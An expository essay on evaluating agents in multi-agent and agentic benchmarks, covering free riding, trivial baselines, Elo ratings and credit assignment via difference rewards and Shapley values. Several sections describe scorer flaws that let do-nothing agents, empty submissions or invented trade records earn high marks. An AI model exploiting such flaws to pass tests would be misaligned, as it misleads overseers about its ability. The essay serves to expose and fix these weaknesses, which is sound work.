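### Free riding under different grading rules

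The numbers in Seeman's assignment are hand-picked. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) examines how free riding depends on skill and grading across a range of teams. Two simulated agents each divide their time between a task and leisure. An agent's skill, between 0 and 1, is the amount of work it does per unit of time. In the simplest version, the team's output is the sum of the two contributions. The team's grade, between 0 and 10, rises smoothly with output and reaches 5 at the pass mark. Each agent's reward is the shared grade multiplied by the square of its own leisure time. The agents learned by trial and error over 50,000 episodes, choosing in each one what percentage of their time to work.

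An agent with skill 0.3 paired with one of skill 0.9 learned to do nothing under soft and medium grading, and worked 20% of the time under hard grading. Under medium grading its partner worked 61% of the time, so by the reward formula the idle agent earned about 6.6 times as much as its partner. When paired with an agent of equal skill, an agent with skill 0.3 worked 64% of the time. That pair still fell short of the pass mark, and each agent earned roughly a sixtieth of what the idle agent did.

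Pass/fail grading, which gave 0 below the pass mark and 10 above it, made free riding more common. The weaker agent contributed nothing whenever the gap in skill was 0.4 or more. For example, an agent of skill 0.5 with a partner of skill 0.9 gave 16% of its time under smooth grades and none under pass/fail. The teams still passed, so a tester who looked only at passes would have missed the free riding.

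The type of task also affected which agent worked more. When the output depended mainly on the smallest contribution, the weaker agent in every unequal pair spent more of its time working than its partner did. In this model, an agent of low skill withdraws where its work adds little to the grade, not on every task, as the defence of waiting would predict.

### Conditional and unconditional waiting

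Waiting shows intelligence when an agent waits because another agent will act, but not when it would wait in any case. Either kind of agent may get a high return.

To see the difference, suppose the agents in the corridor can watch the rubble and clear it at any step. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows how much this changes the problem: once players can observe each other, each has to decide how long to hold out in the hope that someone else will volunteer first. A conditional waiter holds out for, say, ten steps and then clears the rubble if it is still there. An unconditional waiter never clears it. A clearer starts at once. Leaving aside the cost of delay, their returns are:

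| Partner | Clearer's return | Conditional waiter's return | Unconditional waiter's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional waiter | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Unconditional waiter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When paired with an agent that clears the corridor, the two waiters have identical returns, so running more episodes won't distinguish them. When paired with a conditional waiter, the unconditional one scores higher. It has the same advantage as Seeman's weaker student, since its partner ends up doing the work that it never will. The conditional waiter scores higher only when its partner refuses to clear, because it then gets the corridor open while the unconditional one stays stuck. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps of waiting reduce the conditional waiter's return from 0.5 to about 0.45.

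This answers the objection without requiring a tester to value fairness or hard work, because an agent that always waits fails by the standard of return itself as soon as its partners change. Legg and Hutter's measure would also reflect this failure if its range of environments included corridors with both helpful and unhelpful partners. The objection does show that a tester shouldn't mark an agent down merely because it waited.

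GPT-5.6 Sol's restraint was also conditional, but on the payoff rather than on an idle partner. The weak agents in the teamwork model are a less obvious case. Although their partner affected what they learned, the resulting policy doesn't adjust to a new one. Each agent chose its working time before observing anything, so one that had learned to give 0% beside a skilled partner would at first do the same beside an unskilled one, and would need further training to learn to work.

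An agent that waits conditionally needs some intelligence, but perhaps not much. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved small neural networks that played repeated snowdrift games, and used the number of internal nodes as a rough proxy for intelligence. A network with no internal nodes could only cooperate always or never. It needed at least one to respond to the other player, and each node carried a penalty. Networks that responded to their opponents evolved anyway, and as they became more common, selection for additional nodes grew stronger. This is some evidence that dealing with responsive partners rewards ability. But McNally and colleagues stress that the node count measures a network's potential for complex behaviour, not how wisely it behaves, and many of the evolved networks resembled tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's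 last move.

The conditional waiter in the corridor can be simpler still. Clearing the rubble beside an idle partner shows that it can clear rubble, but not that it understood its partner or even looked at it, because the rule "if the rubble is there after ten steps, clear it" would produce the same behavior. If trying to clear an open corridor carries no penalty, the agent could earn exactly the same returns with its sensors switched off, by making the clearing movement at step ten of every episode.

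## How high do policies score that ignore the situation or follow one simple rule?

In the toy corridor environment, an agent with its sensors switched off can earn as much as one that watches the rubble. Researchers have also tested policies that make little or no use of their observations on widely used benchmarks, and some score surprisingly well. Some of these policies do nothing, repeat one action, or play back a fixed sequence, while others follow one or two rules based on what they observe.

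### Doing nothing

Tau-bench tests language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records in a database, and changes them when the company's rules allow it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an agent that ended each task immediately without doing anything. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

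The scoring rule explains this. At the end of a task, the scorer compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left. On some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for a required piece of text. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task doesn't require any text, so an agent that never answers the customer also passes. An agent that output all the data scored slightly higher, with 40% and 9.6%, because a required text can be as short as "4" and is bound to appear somewhere in the output.

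Tau-bench also has a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all k attempts. This penalises unreliable agents, but the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so it scores 38% for any k. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each airline task on any attempt would pass only 24% of the tasks in all four of four attempts, and would rank below the do-nothing agent.

The flaw was still there a year later. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran the released scorer on an empty list of actions, which passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%). The scorer is strict in other respects. When they corrupted a single database change in a passing list of actions, the score fell from 1 to 0. The weakness affects only tasks where the right outcome is no change. A tester could remove it by pairing each impossible request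 with a possible one, such as the same cancellation on a refundable ticket. If agents got credit only for getting both right, an agent that does nothing would fail every pair.

GPT-4o's 35% could be almost any mixture of correct refusals and correct changes, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o did nothing. A higher score is less ambiguous. An agent that passes 80% of the airline tasks gets at most 38 points from tasks that can be passed by doing nothing. The other 42 must come from the 62% of tasks that require action, so it has passed at least two-thirds of those. Its refusals are then also evidence of judgement, because it usually acts when it should.

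Empty answers also earn credit in other tests. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a web-browsing test, accepts an empty reply where the right answer is "N/A". In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an empty submission to WildClawBench, a test of long real-world tasks, received full marks. It scored zero once they checked whether it was valid.

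A model can also score well while doing almost nothing if the software around it does the work, just as an agent can when its partner does the work. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model averaged 96.8. Zhang and colleagues traced the near-tie to two flaws. The surrounding software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results whichever model was running, and the scorer checked the form of a submission but not its contents, so invented records scored as high as correct ones.

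When the models had to do this work themselves and a new scorer compared their records with the true ones, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Replacing only the scorer would have left them tied, because the software would still have submitted the same records for all of them. The script's high score was a sign that the test couldn't detect differences in the models' ability.

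### Repeating one action

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) introduces a benchmark with a slightly more active baseline built in. The benchmark simulates 20 relationships between parties that cooperate and compete at the same time, including the LCD venture between Samsung and Sony. At each step, an agent chooses a single number, its level of cooperation. Besides 16 learning algorithms, the package contains 101 policies that never change this number, enough for one at every percentage point from no cooperation to full cooperation.

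A simple shared project shows how hard such a policy can be to beat. At every step, two agents each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each agent receives 0.4 for every unit of their total effort, and its own effort x costs it 0.5x². If the partner's effort is y, the agent's reward is

0.4(x + y) − 0.5x²

An agent's reward is highest when its effort x is 0.4, whatever its partner does, so no learner can earn more than an agent that always chooses 0.4. When the partner makes a full effort, that agent earns 0.48 per step, while an agent that makes no effort earns 0.40 from its partner's work, or 83% of the maximum.

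The best constant action depends on how the designer assigns the reward. If each agent in the shared project receives the sum of both rewards, the best constant effort rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Pant and Yu's benchmark lets the user switch between private and cooperative rewards, so a tester has to find the best constant action again after each switch.

Suppose a learner beats the best of the 101 constant policies by only 1%. This suggests that the task offers little reward for changing the level of cooperation during an episode, at least to this learner. But the learner may still have needed skill to find its policy, even if carrying it out takes none. It had to find a good level of cooperation from its own experience, while the tester found the best constant by trying all 101.

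Constant policies should do worse where partners remember past moves. Some of Pant and Yu's environments model trust, which builds up or breaks down over time, and others model reciprocity, where partners respond to an agent's recent moves. In these environments, an agent may gain by cooperating early and adjusting later, which a constant policy cannot do.

### Playing back a fixed sequence

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents. It has 14 scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a team of agents fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one unit and sees only the area around it. The scenarios call for tactics such as focus fire, where several units attack the same enemy until it dies, and kiting, where a unit draws enemies into a chase while staying out of their reach. By 2022, trained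 teams were winning nearly every battle in most of the scenarios.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked in *SMACv2* whether these teams had to react to anything. In SMAC, the same units start from the same positions in every episode. A policy is called open-loop if it depends only on the time step and the agent's identity. If nothing in a task is random, a fixed policy produces the same episode every time, so an open-loop policy can match the best policy that observes by replaying its actions.

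To find out how close SMAC comes to this, Ellis and colleagues trained sighted and blind teams with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative agents. The sighted agents received the usual observations plus the time step. The blind ones received only the time step and their own identity, so they never saw an ally or an enemy. In both cases, the training algorithm could use information about the whole battlefield, but the agents had no access to it when they fought. The researchers then tried QMIX, another such algorithm, on the maps that the blind MAPPO teams hadn't completely solved.

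Overall, the blind teams did clearly worse, but the gap varied widely between maps. On several evenly matched maps, including one with three long-range Stalkers and five close-range Zealots on each side, blind MAPPO teams won as often as sighted ones. When eight marines faced nine, or 27 faced 30, the blind teams fell well behind but still had high win rates. On four maps, neither algorithm could train a good blind team. The enemy had more units on all four, but it also had more on the two marine maps, so being outnumbered can't fully explain the failures.

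Four is probably an upper limit on the number of maps where no fixed sequence of actions does well, because an algorithm can fail to find a good sequence that exists. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, blind MAPPO teams learned nothing, but blind QMIX teams did well. Testing only MAPPO would have wrongly suggested that agents must observe to win on that map.

QMIX learns a function that estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The researchers took trained QMIX teams, hid some or all of the information this function uses, and trained a new model to predict the function's estimates from the rest. With everything hidden except the time step, the typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. The error with nothing hidden wasn't much lower.

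This is weaker evidence than the blind teams' victories, which prove directly that winning didn't require observation. The reward still to come shrinks as a battle goes on, so the elapsed time alone should predict some of it. An estimate that is off by only a few per cent can also still rank the wrong action first.

A policy that wins blind isn't necessarily stupid. Its sequence of actions may contain well-timed focus fire, and the training algorithm had to find that sequence among a vast number of useless sequences. But the team can't adapt if an enemy appears somewhere else. The sighted team with the same win rate may or may not be able to, because the map never requires adapting.

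SMACv2, which Ellis and colleagues built as the successor to SMAC, does require agents to respond to the situation. Each episode randomizes the units' types and starting positions, sometimes with the enemies surrounding the agents' team. Units also have the sight and attack ranges they have in StarCraft II, so they differ more from one another. Teams that could not observe the battle failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where teams that could observe it had high win rates. Even the teams that could observe it won only about half of the battles between equal numbers of units, and very few when 20 units faced 23.

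Units in SMAC see so far that teammates mostly observe the same things, and randomness alone doesn't change that. Ellis and colleagues added an optional challenge in which an enemy stays visible only to the first agent that spots it, so the others have to infer where it is or learn it from their teammate's behaviour. Trained teams came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see enemies normally, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates with the restriction.

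### Following one rule

SMACv2 rules out fixed sequences of actions, but a policy that responds to its observations can still be very simple. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested one such policy, the "trivial follower", in their 2012 experiments on social intelligence. Their environments have nine cells joined by random links. A character called Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it passes through, and another called Evil leaves negative ones. Each reward halves at every step until an agent enters the cell and takes it. If Good is in a neighbouring cell, the trivial follower steps towards it. Otherwise it moves at random, trying to avoid Evil.

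When it was alone in the environment, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three standard learning algorithms, Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, got near this level only after 10,000 steps. Their scores dropped sharply when they had to compete for the rewards with the follower, a random agent and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move, and they did no better than the random agent.

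The learners did just as badly without the follower and the oracle, so losing rewards to those two does not explain their low scores. With only the random agent alongside them, the three learners averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms store what they have learned, in a table with a separate entry for every arrangement of the cells' contents. Each additional agent can be in any of nine cells, so it multiplies the number of arrangements by up to nine. Five other agents multiply it by up to 59,049. When the random agent was also removed and the learners had 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA approached 0.2 and QV-learning reached about 0.1. Together, the three collected about as much as one follower does alone.

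The follower does so well because its designers told it the one fact that matters, that Good brings rewards. The learners had to find this out, so their returns reflect how slowly they learn. If Good began to leave the negative rewards instead, the follower would make the same moves and average slightly below −0.5, while a learner could work out that it should now follow Evil.

A similar rule can inflate scores on a modern test. Shao and colleagues examined a task in which a program must work out from data which variables cause which. The task's generator happened to list causes before their effects every time. A program's score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 when it ruled out later variables as causes of earlier ones. The hard part of the task was inferring the direction of causation, and the order of the list revealed it. Shuffling the variables removes this shortcut without making the task harder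 for a method that uses the data.

### Written programs in SMAC

People devised the follower's rule. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead had the coding agent Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read SMAC's source code and write a program to control the units. Codex could then revise the program based on its results, within a limit of 1,600 battles. In battle, each unit runs the program without the language model, using the same information that a trained QMIX agent receives.

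The researchers also had Codex write programs without seeing the source code. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| Map | QMIX | Program written without source code | Program written with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 6.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
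| Corridor: 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

The programs won on the last two maps, which are among the four where Ellis and colleagues' blind teams failed using fixed sequences. The comparison with QMIX is less impressive than it looks, because QMIX had only about two million steps of training here, and Ellis and colleagues had already trained sighted MAPPO teams that succeeded on the corridor map. The programs' scores may also be slightly too high, because Codex kept whichever version scored best in a trial of 100 battles, and the table reports those scores.

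The main rules are short. On the third map, a Stalker attacks unless the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the Stalker has fired in the last few steps. In that case it moves away from all visible enemies, giving more weight to the closest. Each Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers it can see by distance, health and shields, then attacks the top one or walks towards it. All the Zealots use the same formula, so they often choose the same target without communicating. In one battle, five of them attacked one Stalker together for ten steps and then all switched to the next.

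These programs kite and focus their fire, so they aren't trivial for a test of those tactics, but they would be trivial for a test of learning because nothing in them changes from one battle to the next. They also don't need a model of what their teammates know or intend, so a team's high win rate on these maps isn't evidence that its members understand one another. Whatever intelligence went into the programs belongs mostly to Codex, which worked out the rules beforehand.

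The rules also depend heavily on the conditions they were written for. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the units' sight range from 9 to 5, the program's win rate on the third map fell from 100% to 5.7%, although the three Stalkers facing five Zealots still won 93.3% of their battles. They then asked Codex to adapt the program for eight marines to other marine maps, without any trial battles. The adapted program won 94.3% of battles with ten marines against eleven, but none with 27 against 30. Blind MAPPO teams had won many battles on that last map after training on it, so a policy that observes the enemy can still do worse than a blind one that has practised on the map.

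### Publishing the scores of trivial policies

Running most of these policies takes little compute compared with training an agent, and their scores are much more useful when they appear beside every result. In their checklist for benchmark designers, Zhu and colleagues ask for the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, OSWorld (computer use) and KernelBench (writing fast code for graphics chips) gave no such results. Another benchmark met the requirement by including the results of a plain search engine. Low scores are worth publishing too. The do-nothing agent gets 0% on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, so readers know that none of a model's passes came from inaction.

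The comparison only works if the partners are the same too. In Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' environments, a random agent's score drops below its usual 0 when other agents are present, because they take most of the positive rewards. The designer should also state how hard they looked for a good trivial policy. For blind teams on 2c_vs_64zg, the best known fixed sequence went from useless to good when the researchers changed the training algorithm, so a low trivial score can only show that the policies someone tried did badly.

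These figures help a reader interpret a team's win rate. Suppose a team wins 90% of battles on a map where the best blind team also wins 90%, and 60% on a map where blind teams never win. The 60% is much better evidence that the team reacts to what it sees. The 90% could come from a team that reacts well or from one that repeats a fixed sequence of actions. To find out which, the tester has to make a change that a fixed sequence wouldn't work after, such as moving the starting positions.

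## How much of a return is owed to the other agents?

If an agent plays a zero-sum game against a copy of itself, the average return of the two copies is 0, because whatever one wins the other loses. Two chess beginners average 0, and so do two grandmasters, so training could turn the beginners into grandmasters without changing the average.

This matters in practice because researchers often train game-playing agents by self-play, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner. *PyTAG* (2024), which introduces a set of tabletop games for such agents, reports that in most games the win rate stayed close to 50% during training. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, because good players draw. Points were a better guide to progress in games such as Diamant, where agents collected more of them as they learned.

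When the two sides have different roles, their returns can diverge but are still hard to interpret. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. They warn that reward can't show whether the two sides are improving evenly or have both stopped learning.

### What Elo ratings add and leave out

The usual remedy is to save copies of the agent during training, let later versions play earlier ones, and compute Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. After each game, a player's rating R changes to

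R + K(S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), R′ is the opponent's rating, E is the result expected from the two ratings, and K sets the size of the adjustment. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), which rates language-model agents this way, starts them all at 1200 and sets K to 32. A player rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1200, so with K at 32 it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

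An agent that keeps improving beats its older copies, so its Elo rating rises while its self-play return stays at 0. Beating a weak opponent also raises an Elo rating only slightly. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) uses Elo because agents that perform differently can earn similar rewards. For example, a slow agent may win a race from a favourable start, while a faster one loses from a bad start.

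The ratings compare an agent only with the others in its pool, so an agent rated 1500 among weak players may be worse than one rated 1200 among strong ones. *Impartial Games* (2022), which trains agents to play Nim, warns against comparing its self-play ratings with ratings from any other group of players.

A flat rating doesn't prove that learning has stopped, either. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained a single neural network to play both roles in a game of tag between simulated humanoid robots. Its rating climbed steeply for about 5,000 rounds of training and then stayed near 1200, on a scale where the untrained network is rated 0. But the win rates between versions kept changing. The pursuer from round 19,000 was better at catching earlier evaders, and the evaders from rounds 39,000 to 43,000 were better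 at escaping earlier pursuers.

The rating could miss these changes because it combines both roles. A version that wins 80% of its games as pursuer and 20% as evader gets about the same rating as one that wins half its games in each role. The evidence comes from a single training run, though. Hogg and colleagues also warn that some of the robots' unusual moves may exploit errors in the simulated physics.

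A single number also can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three get the same rating, which implies that every game is a toss-up, although the winner is certain. Adding a second copy of C puts B in first place, because B now beats two opponents and loses to only one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists both problems among Elo's well-known drawbacks, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the problem of copies for open rankings of language models. When *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a simulated pool of eight agents, the methods it tested, including Elo, generally made larger errors in ranking the original eight.

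Elo still works better than these examples suggest. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games often violate Elo's assumptions, but that Elo frequently predicted their results better than more complex models. The complex models did better when each player had many games.

A more basic limitation is that Elo takes the result of each game as given. Suppose a tester pairs agents in the corridor and counts the higher return as a win. The waiter beats the clearer every time, and two agents of the same kind draw. The waiter therefore gets the higher rating whatever the mix of agents, even in a population of mostly waiters, where its average return is lower than the clearer's. Elo also cannot rank the members of one team, because they all share the same result.

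### A definition of intelligence that includes the other agents

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make the other agents an explicit part of the measure. They define the social intelligence of an agent π as a weighted average:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i) Σ w(l) · R(π; μ, i, l)

The three sums run over environments μ, positions i in each environment (such as pursuer or evader), and line-ups l of agents that fill the other positions. R is π's expected average reward per step in each combination of these, and the weights w set how much each combination counts. If a tester puts all the weight on one environment, one position and one line-up, Υ is the agent's average reward there. An ordinary benchmark score is therefore a special case of this measure, and testers often choose its line-up without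 much thought.

The line-up needs its own weight because the same agents can make a task easier or harder. Very capable agents raise π's reward if they are on its team and lower it if they are opponents. In the corridor, the waiter has a higher Υ than the clearer if more than two-thirds of the weight is on partners that clear; otherwise the clearer's is higher. No calculation can remove this dependence, so a claim that one agent is more socially intelligent than another is incomplete until the tester names the agents they play with.

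Choosing suitably challenging agents is hard because the tester needs to know how socially intelligent they are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo discuss an earlier proposal that avoids this circularity by working in rounds, with the agents that perform best in one round becoming more common in the next. In the corridor, this would push the mix towards the same two-thirds, where the measure can't distinguish clearers from waiters.

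The definition counts only performance, so an agent that waits and earns a lot has higher social intelligence than a generous or outgoing agent that earns little. *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016) applies the definition to variants of Q-learning in several small environments, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma and a pursuit game, to study how teams and line-ups affect the results.

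### Does the agent respond to the others, or only its reward?

A task can involve several agents without being social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents that each solve a separate maze. If both agents receive the average of their two rewards, their rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent influences what the other does.

They therefore measure action dependency and reward dependency separately. To measure *action dependency*, a tester puts an agent in the same position with two different line-ups of other agents and compares its sequences of actions. The agent's action dependency is the average difference over all such pairs, weighted by how much each line-up matters. *Reward dependency* is the same kind of average for the agent's expected rewards. An agent in the mazes with averaged rewards has only reward dependency, while one that moves aside for others, at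 no gain or loss to itself, has only action dependency.

One measure that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest for the difference between two rewards a and b is |a − b| / (|a| + |b|), which is 0 if the rewards are equal and 1 if one of them is zero and the other isn't. The table applies it to the corridor, under the same assumptions as before. The "blind agent" has its sensors switched off and makes the clearing movement at step ten whatever happens.

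| Agent | Return with a clearer | Return with a partner that never clears | Reward dependency | Does its choice to clear or wait change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Unconditional waiter | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Conditional waiter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Blind agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | No |

The unconditional waiter's return depends entirely on its partner, while the clearer's return changes only a little with a different partner. Action dependency also distinguishes the conditional waiter from the blind agent, which return cannot do because theirs are identical.

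The exact values depend on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. If every agent gets a bonus of 1 for taking part, the waiter's returns become 2 and 1, and its reward dependency falls from 1 to 0.33, while the clearer's falls from 0.2 to 0.08. When one return is positive and the other negative, this formula always gives 1, even if both are tiny.

High reward dependency is not a fault in an agent either. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want it in a test of social ability, because otherwise an agent would gain nothing from dealing well with others. In Pina and colleagues' warehouse, each box takes two robots to carry, so a hard-working robot delivers nothing if its only partner is idle. Its reward dependency can be 1, the same as that of an agent that only waits. The two differ in how much the team depends on them.

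### The difference reward

One way to discount other agents' help is to take their actions as given and compare what an agent did only with what it could have done instead. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, define an agent's "intelligence" this way, as the share of its possible actions that would have earned it no more than the action it took. They deliberately do not distinguish sophistication from dumb luck.

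If waiting and clearing are the only possible actions, an agent that waits while the other clears has an intelligence of 1, because it would have earned less by clearing. If both clear, each has an intelligence of only one-half, because either would have earned more by waiting. The measure is useful for finding equilibria, since every agent's intelligence is 1 in a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show which agent opened the corridor.

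Another measure in the same work does. Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. Researchers now usually call it the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(without i)

Let G, the whole team's result, be 1 if the corridor gets opened and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the team has one clearer and one waiter. It would fail without the clearer, so the clearer's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. It would still succeed without the waiter, so the waiter's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

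Wolpert and Tumer wanted a reward that agents could learn from. A team reward is hard to learn from in a large system because everyone else's actions obscure the effect of one agent's. They compare it to judging what a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, does by the output of the whole US economy. Subtracting G(without i) removes much of what the other agents caused. It also keeps agent i's interests in line with the team's because G(without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount.

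The difference reward doesn't show who did the work when agents can replace each other. If two clearers can each do the job alone, the corridor still opens when either one is removed, so both get 0, just like an agent that waits. This is correct for the designer's purposes, since one of them could have stopped working without lowering the team's return. But a tester can't tell from a 0 whether an agent was idle or redundant.

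The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose each pair of working robots delivers five boxes, and three of the four robots work while one is idle. The team delivers five boxes and would still deliver five without any one robot, so every robot has a difference reward of 0. If all four worked, the team would deliver ten boxes, but only five without any one robot. Each robot's difference reward would then be 5, for a total of 20, twice what the team delivered.

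### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent gets credit for the amount by which the result rises when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the result that a group S achieves on its own, and n is the number of agents, then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S that don't include i

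The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

With one clearer and one waiter, the result rises from 0 to 1 when the clearer joins, whether it joins first or last, so the clearer gets 1 and the waiter gets 0, as with the difference reward. With two clearers, the first to join gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each averages one-half. In the warehouse with one idle robot, the three workers get 5/3 of a box each and the idle robot gets nothing.

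*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to train teams of language models, and lists the properties that make the division of credit fair. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent with no effect gets none, and the credits add up to the team's result. An agent that makes the result worse gets negative credit. The cook in Heo and colleagues' kitchen who left ingredients in awkward places might be an example, if the others would have served more soups without it.

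*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* adds that Shapley credit prevents free riding. This is true only if the tester measures the right team result. Suppose the tester counts how many agents reach the exit, which sounds reasonable in the corridor. A clearer alone gets one agent out, a waiter alone gets none, and together they get two. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Team | Team's result | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
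|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer and waiter | 1 if the corridor is opened | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Two clearers | 1 if the corridor is opened | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Clearer and waiter | Number of agents that exit | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Two clearers | Number of agents that exit | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

When the tester counts exits, the waiter gets credit for walking through a corridor that its partner opened. Its difference reward is 1, the same as that of a clearer paired with another clearer. This is calculated correctly, since one more agent did get out, but the count reflects who benefited from the work as well as who did it. To find out who did the work, the tester has to measure a result that only doing the work can change.

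An agent's Shapley value also depends on its team. The same clearer, doing the same work, gets 1 when paired with a waiter, 0.5 when paired with another clearer and 0.1 in a team of ten clearers. Estimating an agent's ability still requires averaging over line-ups, as in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition.

Shapley values can set compensation between agents as well as measure each agent's contribution. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses them to guide bargaining between language-model agents that each pursue their own reward. In its example of two agents in an escape room, both have the same Shapley value, and their payoffs include compensation based on it. With two agents, equal values mean only that each would achieve the same alone, not that both worked equally hard.

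### Who replaces the agent that is removed?

Both measures depend on what the team would have achieved without one of its members. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, which can give different answers.

Wolpert and Tumer keep the record of the episode, set the agent's part to a fixed value such as zero, and recalculate the result without working out how the other agents would have reacted. A tester can instead rerun the episode without the agent and let the others react.

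In one episode, a clearer removes the rubble from the corridor at once, so a conditional waiter, which would otherwise have cleared it after ten steps, does nothing. If the tester deletes the clearer from the record, the rubble stays, and the clearer's difference reward is 1. If the tester instead reruns the episode without the clearer, the waiter clears the rubble, and the clearer's difference reward is 0. Shapley values based on reruns are 0.5 for each agent, although only the clearer did anything in the original episode.

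Both answers are valid. The edited record shows which agents did the work in that episode, and the new run shows which agents the team could have managed without. New runs come closer to measuring ability, because they give the conditional waiter credit for something it could have done but would give an unconditional waiter no credit.

The tester can also fill the empty place with another agent. When paired with an unconditional waiter, a clearer has a difference reward of 1 if its place is left empty, 0.5 if the replacement clears half the time, and 0 if the replacement is another clearer. A published difference reward therefore means little without a description of the replacement.

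### Help that nobody sees

The choice of replacement matters even more when an agent helps by not doing something. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free. The driver who takes the space benefits without knowing that anyone helped.

Malenfant and Richards use a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents get another 1 when both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call such an unseen act of help a hidden gift.

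Suppose agent A opens its door and drops the key, and agent B then opens the other door. A's difference reward measures how much A contributed to opening B's door, and it depends on what the tester compares A with. If the tester removes A, the key stays where it was at the start, and B finds it and opens the door anyway, so A's difference reward is 0. If the tester instead replaces A with an agent that keeps the key, B's door stays shut and A's difference reward is 1.

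The agents also struggled to learn the value of the gift. Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, and after training, every group opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. One of the algorithms was COMA, which compares each action with the agent's alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed, an idea closely related to the difference reward. The trained COMA agents also dropped the key less often than random agents.

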